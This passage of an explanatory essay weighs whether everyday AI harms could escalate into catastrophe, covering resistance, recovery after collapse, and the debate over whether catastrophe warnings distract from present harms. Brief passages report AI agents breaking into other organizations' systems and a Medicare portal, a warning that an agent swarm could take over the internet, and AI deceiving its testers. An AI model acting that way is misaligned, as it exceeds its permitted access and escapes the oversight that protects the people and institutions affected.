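Courts can act before scientists answer that question. Families sued the AI companion company Character.AI over the deaths of users who were minors. In October 2026 the company, once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). By early December a buyer had bid just over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. Character.AI said the service would continue but the accounts of users under 18 would not move to the new owner.

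The lawsuits show that harming users can be very expensive for a company, which gives its competitors a reason to be careful. But this pressure came only after children had died. The bankruptcy also doesn't show how much the chatbots contributed to those deaths, and a company can fail for many other reasons.

### From a rare harm to a large number

Suppose 300 million people each have one conversation with a chatbot every day, and severe potential for reality distortion occurs at the rate found for Claude. Then the number of such conversations is

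300,000,000 × 0.00076 = 228,000 a day

or about 83 million a year. A harm that occurs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand can therefore happen on an enormous scale.

The number of people involved is much less certain, because the rate applies to conversations. If the same people had these conversations every day, only 228,000 people would be involved. If the conversations were spread at random, the chance that a particular person had at least one in a year would be

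1 − (1 − 0.00076)^365 ≈ 24%

which is about 73 million people. The truth is probably far from the random case, since a person who believes in a conspiracy tends to return to the subject. But the two estimates differ by a factor of about 300, and a study of separate conversations can't tell us which is closer.

Even the higher figure would not be evidence that institutions are weakening. More than a million people die on the world's roads every year, and governments, courts and hospitals keep working. An institution can serve a population in which many people hold false beliefs, as long as enough of its staff do their jobs and enough of the public cooperates. False beliefs also do less political damage when they differ from person to person, because a user who thinks a neighbor is a spy is unlikely to form a movement with one who thinks himself a prophet.

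A much smaller number of mistakes could do more damage to institutions if the mistakes were concentrated or shared, as might happen if courts and agencies all relied on one model. If doctors across a country could no longer spot tumors without AI, one software failure would reduce every hospital's capacity at once. This makes the Polish study more relevant to the escalation argument than the much larger count of troubling conversations, though the study covers only four medical centers.

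To find out whether AI is weakening institutions, researchers would have to measure the institutions themselves. They could check whether hospitals make more mistakes when their AI systems are down, whether judges who use AI have more decisions overturned, or whether losing candidates' supporters accept results less often in places where deepfakes were common. An increase in any of these problems, compared with similar places that used less AI, would be more direct evidence for the escalation argument than the number of people who changed their minds in a chat.

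## Would societies correct course, and could they recover if they did not?

People usually react when a technology hurts them, so AI's harms may never build up as far as the escalation scenarios assume. If civilization did collapse, the survivors might rebuild it. Either possibility could defeat the escalation argument, which holds only if societies fail to correct course and the damage is permanent.

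### The missing resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences finds the same gaps in Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" and Kulveit's gradual disempowerment. Both scenarios include feedback that makes harms worse but almost none that reduces them. They treat society as passive and assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere. They also leave out organized conflict, although workers, voters and governments have fought over most disruptive technologies. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the assumption that a technology develops by its own logic and society simply absorbs the result.

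The charge is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of accumulating risk zigzags to show local recoveries, and she argues that society's capacity for self-correction shrinks as harms pile up. But she doesn't show how quickly it shrinks, and she lists as an open question how we could recognize the point where correcting feedback "can no longer contain an escalating process". She and Jedlička disagree about how strong this capacity is, and nobody has measured it.

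Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events, including how people interpret them. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Likewise, voters who blame AI for layoffs caused by high interest rates will still demand limits on AI. Political correction could therefore come before economists agree on how AI is affecting employment, but it could also address the wrong cause.

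People also organize. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers threatened by AI today are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. But people whose jobs or businesses depend on AI can organize too. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" opposed by "anti-AI radicals".

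Early decisions can last a long time because changing them later is expensive. Britain settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks by law in 1846, and a single standard replaced more than 20 incompatible widths in the United States. This persistence could help or hurt. A rule that only a human judge may sentence someone to prison might survive for generations, but so might a welfare agency's dependence on one company's software.

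Jedlička expects the European Union's worker protections and China's tight political control to produce different outcomes from America's lighter regulation. Such differences make a global loss of human influence less likely, since a country that kept people in charge would show others that it could be done. However, that country might stop doing so if its rivals became much richer or militarily stronger by delegating more to machines.

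Finally, people may become attached to AI or rebel against it. Jedlička cites a 2026 study in which young children bonded within days with robots that couldn't talk, and took comfort from them when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such companions might defend them. Others might feel that AI is taking away their freedom and, as people often do in that situation, try to get it back.

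Jedlička combines these mechanisms in the idea of a "social singularity". The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress accelerates beyond control and transforms the world. A social singularity happens when the expectation of that point causes an upheaval large enough to change the course of AI development. For example, voters in several large countries might become convinced that machines will take nearly every job within five years, and elect governments that ban the training of more powerful models. The upheaval would happen before the machines arrived, and the bans might prevent the prediction from coming true.

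This is a useful correction to scenarios in which billions of people lose their livelihoods and do little about it, but it doesn't show that societies will correct course. Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong any mechanism is or when it would prevail over the others, and he says the timing of a social singularity is hard to predict. He also warns against survivorship bias. We know that earlier societies escaped their technological traps because we are here to study them, but that doesn't guarantee that we will escape the next one.

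### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more confident that societies would correct course. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give people time to adapt.

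"AI as Normal Technology" divides technological change into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organizations rebuild their work around them. Progress at the first stage can be very fast without speeding up the last. Electric power, for instance, barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

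Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators can make them more cautious. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

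They also argue that counting users exaggerates how far AI has spread. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Someone who uses a chatbot for one hour in a 40-hour week counts as a user, though 97.5% of that person's work is unchanged. Both the number of users and what AI can do have grown enormously since then, but the distinction between how many people use AI and how much they use it still matters. Employment had not generally collapsed by late 2026, which fits the prediction. The historian Lee Vinsel goes further. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), he told other historians that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

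Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the first half of the escalation argument but reject its conclusion. They write that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the erosion of democracy become far more important than the catastrophes that AI safety researchers usually discuss. They compare their concern with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, and consider such risks extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential".

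Slow adoption by institutions helps less against harms from AI that people use on their own. A hospital needs years to reorganize around AI, but a lonely teenager can start relying on a chatbot immediately. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, concedes that the harmful effects of AI companions and flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise. It adds that "normal" doesn't mean predictable, and that societies need resilience against such diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

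Gradual disempowerment is supposed to take decades, so showing that AI's effects will take decades, as the normal-technology view holds, doesn't refute it. A slower process gives people more chances to intervene, but it also makes each year's change easier to overlook. The normal-technology view therefore counters gradual disempowerment only if people use the extra time to intervene.

### How the view changed in 2026

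In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI was really normal. He agreed that its effects on jobs had been slow, but was much more worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and dangerous abilities that even developers don't foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accepted that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", so slow diffusion offers no protection against deliberate misuse. They saw a real risk to schools, hospitals and power grids, and did not expect the transition to be smooth by default.

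Narayanan and Kapoor still thought that societies could adapt to AI, as they had to computer worms. When worms first spread through the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported weaknesses. But Narayanan and Kapoor called governments' efforts to build resilience against AI "underwhelming". The US federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures, such as independent audits, that people wanted despite disagreeing about AI's dangers.

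By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were founding a research organization to work on the problem. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they wrote that existing institutions provide stability but "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose", and that resilience is the most neglected defense against AI's risks. They also warned against protecting the status quo for its own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

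These statements are much less comforting than the phrase "normal technology" suggests. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes of our preparedness for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". The later essays give reasons to doubt that we are on track. If the institutions that must make corrections need serious reform and governments are doing little, the optimism depends on people changing what they are doing now.

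The view could also be badly wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. If so, the early years would look reassuring even if the later ones went badly. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that if they are mistaken, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. They also say there that keeping AI under control doesn't seem particularly hard. The OpenAI agents that broke into other organizations' systems in 2026 count against this, though the agents lacked the usual safeguards.

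### What people have actually done

People are already resisting some of AI's harms. The escalation argument depends on which harms they resist and whether their resistance changes anything.

Opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, has had some of the clearest effects. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local campaigns, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that opponents had helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, though only $18 billion of that was blocked. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a huge data center after residents protested about its use of water and electricity, but the developer then pursued a revised plan outside the city. Residents mostly object to noise, water use and electricity bills. Their opposition may slow AI down as a side effect, but many of them would be satisfied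 if a data center recycled its water and paid for its own power, which would not protect people's jobs or votes.

Resistance to AI in schools has sometimes succeeded and sometimes faded. South Korea introduced AI textbooks in March 2025, but after teachers and parents complained, its parliament voted that August to strip them of their status as official textbooks. China issued guidelines in 2025 that bar primary school pupils from using open-ended text generators on their own. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 but dropped the ban four months later. Criticism of AI in education continues. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), presented in a university lecture series in November, argues that "normal" is the wrong word for it.

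Unions have won some specific protections. The 2023 Hollywood screenwriters' strike ended with rules on how studios may use AI. In July 2025, American video game performers approved a contract that requires companies to get their consent before making digital copies of them. These agreements show that workers can shape how employers use AI while employers still need them. But only about a tenth of American employees belong to a union, and the young people who seem to be losing out most so far can't strike because companies never hired them.

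Voters can also express their concerns through elections. In November 2025, two Democrats won seats on the commission that regulates electricity in Georgia, by wide margins, after a campaign about rising power bills in which data centers were a major issue. The 2026 midterms are harder to interpret, since voters who punished the president's party had many reasons to do so.

New laws have followed, and so have efforts to undo them. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. California then passed a law that makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy. But that December, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Investors and technology executives had already launched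 a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favored strict rules. The European Commission also proposed delaying parts of the EU's main AI law that had not yet taken effect.

Jedlička is therefore right that correcting feedback exists, and that opponents organize against it. The record is less encouraging about accumulative harms. People have resisted most effectively when they could see the harm, knew whom to blame and could appeal to someone with power. A town can vote against a building, but it is much harder to hold a vote against the slow loss of skills or the thousands of separate decisions that make an agency dependent on software.

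### Could correction come too late?

Kasirzadeh and other defenders of the escalation argument can accept that people react and still expect the reaction to fail, partly because it may be too slow. The Robodebt scheme lasted more than four years, and the Dutch policy lasted ten years after the government's own lawyer had questioned it. The table shows how much a harm would grow during such delays at different illustrative doubling times.

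| Time for the harm to double | Growth after 4 years | Growth after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 times | 1,024 times |
| 4 years | 2 times | 5.7 times |
| 10 years | 1.3 times | 2 times |

A harm that doubles every year may overwhelm institutions that can cope with one that doubles every decade. No harm can double forever, and a fast-growing one is more likely to provoke a fast response, so the delay matters most when a harm grows quickly without being noticed. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal was somewhat like this, since even the company didn't document it for nearly two months.

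AI could also weaken a society's ability to correct course. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes this as a "capacity cascade". An agency that moves from one emergency to the next reassigns the analysts who study slow problems. Some of them leave, nobody trains replacements, and eventually the agency can't tell that it needs such analysts. The paper adds that AI systems may lock in the values that prevailed when governments adopted them. If moral views later change, officials might no longer have the skill or authority to update the systems.

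In the paper's simulation, human institutions lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years. Adding ways for people to contest AI decisions, and rules that direct attention to the most important problems, delays this to 25 to 35 years but doesn't prevent it. The researcher chose the equations and did not fit them to any real government, so we can't use these numbers as a forecast. The simulation illustrates how a remedy could fail because it depends on the ability that is disappearing, as in the toy model of thresholds.

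The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't suggest that such a decline is far advanced. Legislatures could still pass laws, courts could hear cases and unions could bargain. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the US government's weak response on decades of accumulating procedures and veto points. That problem is much older than modern AI, but it leaves slow institutions with less capacity to lose.

Resistance could also make things worse. Jedlička thinks conflict over AI might turn violent, and he doesn't assume that the resisters would win. Governments might suppress an uprising and emerge stronger, which could delay change for decades or set a society's path permanently. The Luddites, for example, failed to get rid of the looms. The British government sent soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

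The history of the printing press shows how much harm can occur before a society corrects course. The press spread the ideas of the Reformation across Europe, and Jedlička considers it a plausible contributor to the conflicts that followed, including the Thirty Years' War, which killed millions of people. Europe eventually corrected course by finding ways for Protestants and Catholics to live together, but this took more than a century, and a similar conflict today could involve nuclear weapons.

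### Could survivors rebuild?

If societies failed to correct course and civilization collapsed, the harm would be existential only if humanity never recovered. The history of very large losses gives some reason to hope that it would recover. The figures below are approximate, and historians dispute several of them.

| Event | Share killed | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death in Europe, 1347–1353 | A quarter to a half of Europeans | Most states survived, and the population recovered over about two centuries |
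| Epidemics and conquest in the Americas after 1492 | Up to 90% of the inhabitants | The Aztec and Inca states fell, though many of their peoples survived |
| Influenza pandemic, 1918–1920 | 1–5% of the world | The world's population soon resumed its growth |
| Second World War | About 3% of the world | Germany and Japan were richer than before the war by the late 1950s |

In *The Precipice*, Ord concludes from the Black Death that civilization would probably survive a similar death rate worldwide. He adds that people have built civilizations independently at least seven times, and that survivors would have advantages their ancestors lacked, such as domesticated plants and animals, books, cities full of refined metal, and the knowledge that an advanced civilization is possible.

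In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill similarly concludes that humanity would probably recover even from a catastrophe that killed 99% of people. That would leave about 80 million survivors, roughly as many people as lived on Earth 3,000 years ago. The population would return to its present size in about 460 years if it grew by 1% a year, or in about 4,600 years if it grew by 0.1% a year.

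Ord and MacAskill differ somewhat about whether a lack of fuel would hinder recovery. The industrial revolution ran on coal that lay close to the surface, and people have burned much of it. MacAskill worries that this could make a second industrial revolution harder, and sees it as a reason to leave the remaining coal in the ground. Ord thinks survivors could reach coal more easily than people in the 18th century did, because they could use abandoned mines and stockpiles. The answer may depend on how long the collapse lasted, since mines flood and stockpiles decay.

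The Aztec and Inca states never recovered, although humanity did, so these examples offer only limited reassurance. People can also recover from a disaster and build a much worse society than the old one. Sienicki and Sienicki note that recovery only has to preserve or restore the capacity for "a viable human civilizational future", without reproducing today's institutions or technologies. People will disagree about what that future includes.

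### What global interdependence changes

Kasirzadeh answers the historical objection by pointing to global interdependence. A collapse today might reach every continent, whereas Rome's fall left China untouched.

Such wide damage gives some reason to expect a slower recovery. When one region collapses, its neighbors can send food, buy its goods and preserve its knowledge. Much of the learning of ancient Greece survived in Constantinople and the Islamic world while western Europe was in disorder. After a global collapse, there might be no neighbors able to help. Modern production is also specialized, so even survivors with skilled engineers couldn't make advanced computer chips without machines and materials from many other countries.

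But a collapse followed by a slow recovery would not be irreversible. To show that recovery would be impossible, Kasirzadeh would have to identify something that would keep stopping survivors from rebuilding, century after century. An engineered disease that remained in circulation or a climate in which people couldn't farm might do this. Interconnection by itself wouldn't, because a collapse breaks the connections. Isolated communities would be poorer but also safer from one another's failures.

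Most of the AI harms in the "perfect storm" would also end with the collapse, because deepfakes, surveillance networks, trading programs and the machines that replaced workers all need electricity. Once the power failed for good, human labor would be needed again. Distrust and the loss of practical skills would last longer, but a generation that had to grow its own food would relearn some skills quickly. Kasirzadeh's reply therefore doesn't defeat the objection, because the ordinary harms of AI might cause a civilization to collapse but seem unlikely to prevent its recovery.

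### Why permanent loss of control is different

The argument that societies would recover assumes that survivors would be free to rebuild. If people were permanently disempowered, there might be nothing to rebuild, because the farms, factories and power stations would never have stopped working. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this outcome need not begin with a disaster, so the recovery from the Black Death is not evidence about how it would end.

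MacAskill is optimistic about recovery from collapse, but he regards the lock-in of bad values as one of the greatest dangers humanity faces. He thinks advanced AI could allow a single ideology or regime to last indefinitely, since software can be copied exactly and doesn't age.

The more relevant history is how bad rulers have lost power. Dictators die, lose wars, run out of money, or find that their soldiers won't shoot. AI could weaken all of these limits. A regime would not need an heir if a machine carried out the dead ruler's instructions, automated forces would not refuse an order, and a world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it.

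None of this guarantees that the loss would be permanent. Machines break, software has flaws, and people who control different AI systems may turn against one another. The loss could be global only if the differences between countries that Jedlička describes disappeared or stopped mattering.

The prospect of recovery is therefore a strong reply to the fear that AI's everyday harms will cause an irreversible collapse, but it hardly answers the fear of gradual disempowerment. To avoid disempowerment, people have to correct course early, while employers, armies and governments still need them.

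## Does concern about catastrophe distract from present harms, or the other way round?

Responding early to problems with AI takes public attention, money and lawmakers' time, all of which are limited. The distraction claim is that talk of AI catastrophe draws these away from the harms AI is doing now. People who expect a takeover by powerful AI can object that work on everyday harms uses up effort needed to prevent it. Both complaints come from the old dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, but they are claims about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against them.

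### The slowdown calls of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors, and this could outrun people's ability to control it. The second is his alarm at the swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked into another AI firm. He warns that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet.

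Amodei proposes to slow AI development, not stop it. Under the plan, Anthropic gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, and that the public would also gain time to discuss how to use AI.

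*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Days earlier, an Anthropic employee had resigned and accused industry leaders of "gambling with our lives", according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026).

Two days later, The Intercept published a reply, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026). It argues that talk of existential risk gives executives a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms, whatever they believe. Lennard found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centers and AI in classrooms. The people who profit from AI would probably also profit from investment in AI safety.

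Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that executives who warn that their product could wipe out humanity are also advertising its power and asking for enormous investment. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, their calls would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favor the companies they are supposed to restrain.

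The timing fits Lennard's suspicion, but it fits a sincere warning equally well, since the resignation and the disclosure of the hacking had just happened. The financial evidence is a stronger objection to the theory that the warnings were a sales pitch. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell amid the warnings, and Altman had just ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public that year, citing the amount of safety work still to do. The executives might still have had a selfish motive, since Berkowitz suggests that voluntary restraint may have been their only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

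Lennard's argument doesn't depend on motives, though, because even a sincere and useful plan could distract from present harms. The content of Amodei's plan gives her argument some support. The essay names serious economic disruption as one of AI's risks, but the evaluators would examine the safety of models and have no power over electricity bills, police surveillance or what happens in classrooms. If Congress adopted the whole plan and then considered AI dealt with, most of the harms that worry Lennard would continue, although slower progress might delay some job losses.

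### What exactly gets diverted?

The distraction claim predates this exchange. Hanna and Bender made a well-known case for it in Scientific American, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*. In 2023, Nature's editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in its reply to them. Critics use "distraction" to mean at least four different things.

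One is public attention. Somebody who has just read about extinction may care less about a biased hiring program.

Some critics also fault news coverage. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Nancy Jecker suggests that outlets looking for clicks are tempted to emphasize distant disasters. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) complains that journalists repeated an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, but seldom asked for evidence. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University told ABC News that the media hype existential risk out of proportion to its likelihood.

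Critics also worry about where research money goes. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that talk of catastrophe leads investors to fund philosophers who study AI's future threats.

Finally, the two concerns may compete for lawmakers' time. Mulgan (2026) writes in *The AI distraction machine* that technology companies promote work on the safety of their models "nearly always as an alternative to government legislation". Mulgan's main example is the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one with democracy, rights and fairness.

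One kind of distraction can happen without the others. Voters might worry mostly about their jobs while a legislature spends its hearings on superintelligence.

### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

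The researchers divided participants into four groups. One saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Another saw five about immediate dangers, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used real headlines but had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

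Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. Testing many hypotheses would produce some differences by chance, so the last column gives the result after correcting for this.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Statistically significant? |
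|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
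| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

If the headlines distracted people, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only one of the seven fell, and the drop did not recur in the larger third study. That study included no Britons, so a small effect in Britain remains possible. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. People in the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and expected the two to have about equally large impacts.

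This is good evidence that people can worry more about one danger from AI without worrying less about another. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of repeated coverage, because participants read only five headlines.

The experiments barely address other kinds of distraction. A person can give two dangers high ratings, but an editor who puts an extinction story on the front page has to leave something else off it. Nobody in the control group missed a story about wrongful arrests because one about extinction had replaced it. Foundations and legislatures also have limited money and time, which don't increase when people worry about more things. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes rightly claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

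### Grants and laws

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction claim as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies frame those debates around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

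There seems to be little evidence that fear of extinction drives investment in AI or gives executives their influence over the debate. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in a single year, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives have long dominated debates about their own industries, including tobacco and energy, where they usually played the dangers down. Companies also have to respond to present harms that hurt their reputation, as Google did when it took an image generator offline for producing historically inaccurate and biased pictures.

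The legislative record also counts against the claim. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which shows that opponents of regulation can threaten protection against both kinds of harm at once. States still passed laws addressing both kinds of harm that year.

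Grants to critics of the AI industry also continued after extinction became a popular subject in the spring of 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna directs research, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

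None of these figures shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Suppose a newspaper printed 10 articles a month about AI's present harms in 2022 and 20 in 2023. If it would have printed 30 without the extinction stories, those stories displaced 10 articles a month even though coverage doubled. Interest in all AI topics surged after ChatGPT's release, so growth alone doesn't rule out displacement. A better test would compare how much similar legislatures or foundations did about present harms after some had taken up existential risk and others had not.

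Swoboda and colleagues concede that a company could divert attention from current harms if it talked only about abstract future systems and explicitly played those harms down. Remedies may also compete, since removing biased and toxic material from training data helps with present harms but might do nothing to prevent a takeover. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper is not entirely independent of the dispute.

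Self-interest can also lead people to emphasize present harms. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that current problems deserved full attention and was skeptical of futuristic predictions. A company racing to build more powerful AI may prefer that regulators look only at today's products.

### The reverse charge

Someone who expects a decisive catastrophe would say that an engineer who spends a year making hiring software fairer has lost a year that could have gone into keeping powerful AI under control. Ord's warning about risk factors supports this view, because people may relabel good causes they already favored as protection against extinction.

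A common reply, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty, is that AI is dangerous only in combination with carelessness, greed, poor regulation and similar faults. On this view, we already have good reasons to reduce these faults, and doing so will also prevent the catastrophe, so there is little need to spend much on takeover scenarios.

They accept that reducing such failings would prevent many serious risks, but reject the conclusion. Researchers may have to study takeovers to learn which failings matter most. Humanity might also get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligent system, whereas a government can repeal a bad benefits rule and compensate its victims. And a law that made hiring software fairer would not give anyone a way to stop an AI agent from deceiving its testers.

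The charge that concern about present harms distracts from catastrophe is stronger the sooner powerful AI arrives. If Amodei's warning about the next 6 to 12 months is right, a ten-year program to rebuild trust in public institutions will barely have begun when the danger comes. Someone making this charge could also cite the toy model of accumulating harm, in which the remedy could wait 20 years. But people in that society would suffer the harms in the meantime, and they wouldn't know how long they could safely wait.

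There is little evidence that work on present harms takes much away from work on powerful AI. Researchers in the two fields seldom collaborate and often have different training. A sociologist who lost foundation funding to study welfare software would probably not start designing safeguards for AI agents. The two fields are more likely to compete for resources they both need, such as a regulator's few technical staff or legislators' time.

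### Which worries move people to act?

Some people who fear catastrophe think that campaigners should talk less about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want the public to demand protection against severe AI risks, including extinction. The Seismic Foundation and its partners tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what would motivate people. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

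They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw each message about three times on average. Unlike the ratings in the headline experiments, this method forces people to choose between concerns.

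Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall and ranked worst or second-worst in most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. They suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger they have never experienced. They also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

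If this is right, extinction competes poorly with other concerns for the public's attention, which is consistent with the headline experiments. But the British petition experiments suggest that a message that appeals to people in a survey may not get them to act. Similarly, people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the issue to politics, because they often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

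In September 2026, legislators begged the Speaker of the House of Representatives to keep it in session and do something about AI, according to Berkowitz. The unpopularity of data centers and the approaching election probably helped, but extinction warnings from inside the industry also seem to have moved politicians, even though the survey suggested that such warnings do little to persuade voters.

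People who mainly fear an AI takeover run a risk if they campaign on everyday harms, because voters worried about jobs and children may be satisfied with retraining programs and age limits for chatbots.

### If the escalation argument is right

The two concerns would overlap much more if present harms could grow into a catastrophe. Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped gather signatures for a 2023 statement on extinction risk, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the two kinds of harm already share causes. Developers can't reliably make AI systems do what they intend, and competition pushes companies to release systems before checking them properly. One health care program was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but it measured need by past spending. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. Bales expects poorly chosen targets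 like this to do more damage as systems become more powerful.

They compare this to climate change, where governments have to deal with air pollution and today's disasters while also preventing worse ones. They admit that the work sometimes differs, however, and common causes don't remove the need to choose. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an AI takeover is 5% and the chance of an accumulative catastrophe is 1%. A grant of $1 million could reduce the first risk by a thousandth of its size or the second by a hundredth:

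5% × 0.001 = 0.005 percentage points

1% × 0.01 = 0.01 percentage points

The grant would do twice as much good against the smaller risk. If the chance of a takeover were 20%, the same grant would reduce that risk by 0.02 points, and the priority would reverse. People who fully agree about the escalation argument could therefore still disagree about where the money should go.

The argument could also distract from some present harms by giving priority to others that spread, weaken institutions or become hard to reverse. A fault shared by every hospital's diagnostic software would rank far above a wrongful arrest like Porcha Woodruff's. A funder who cared only about escalation might then neglect the kind of injustice that many critics of catastrophe talk want to stop.

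## Which measures against today's harms would also reduce the larger danger?

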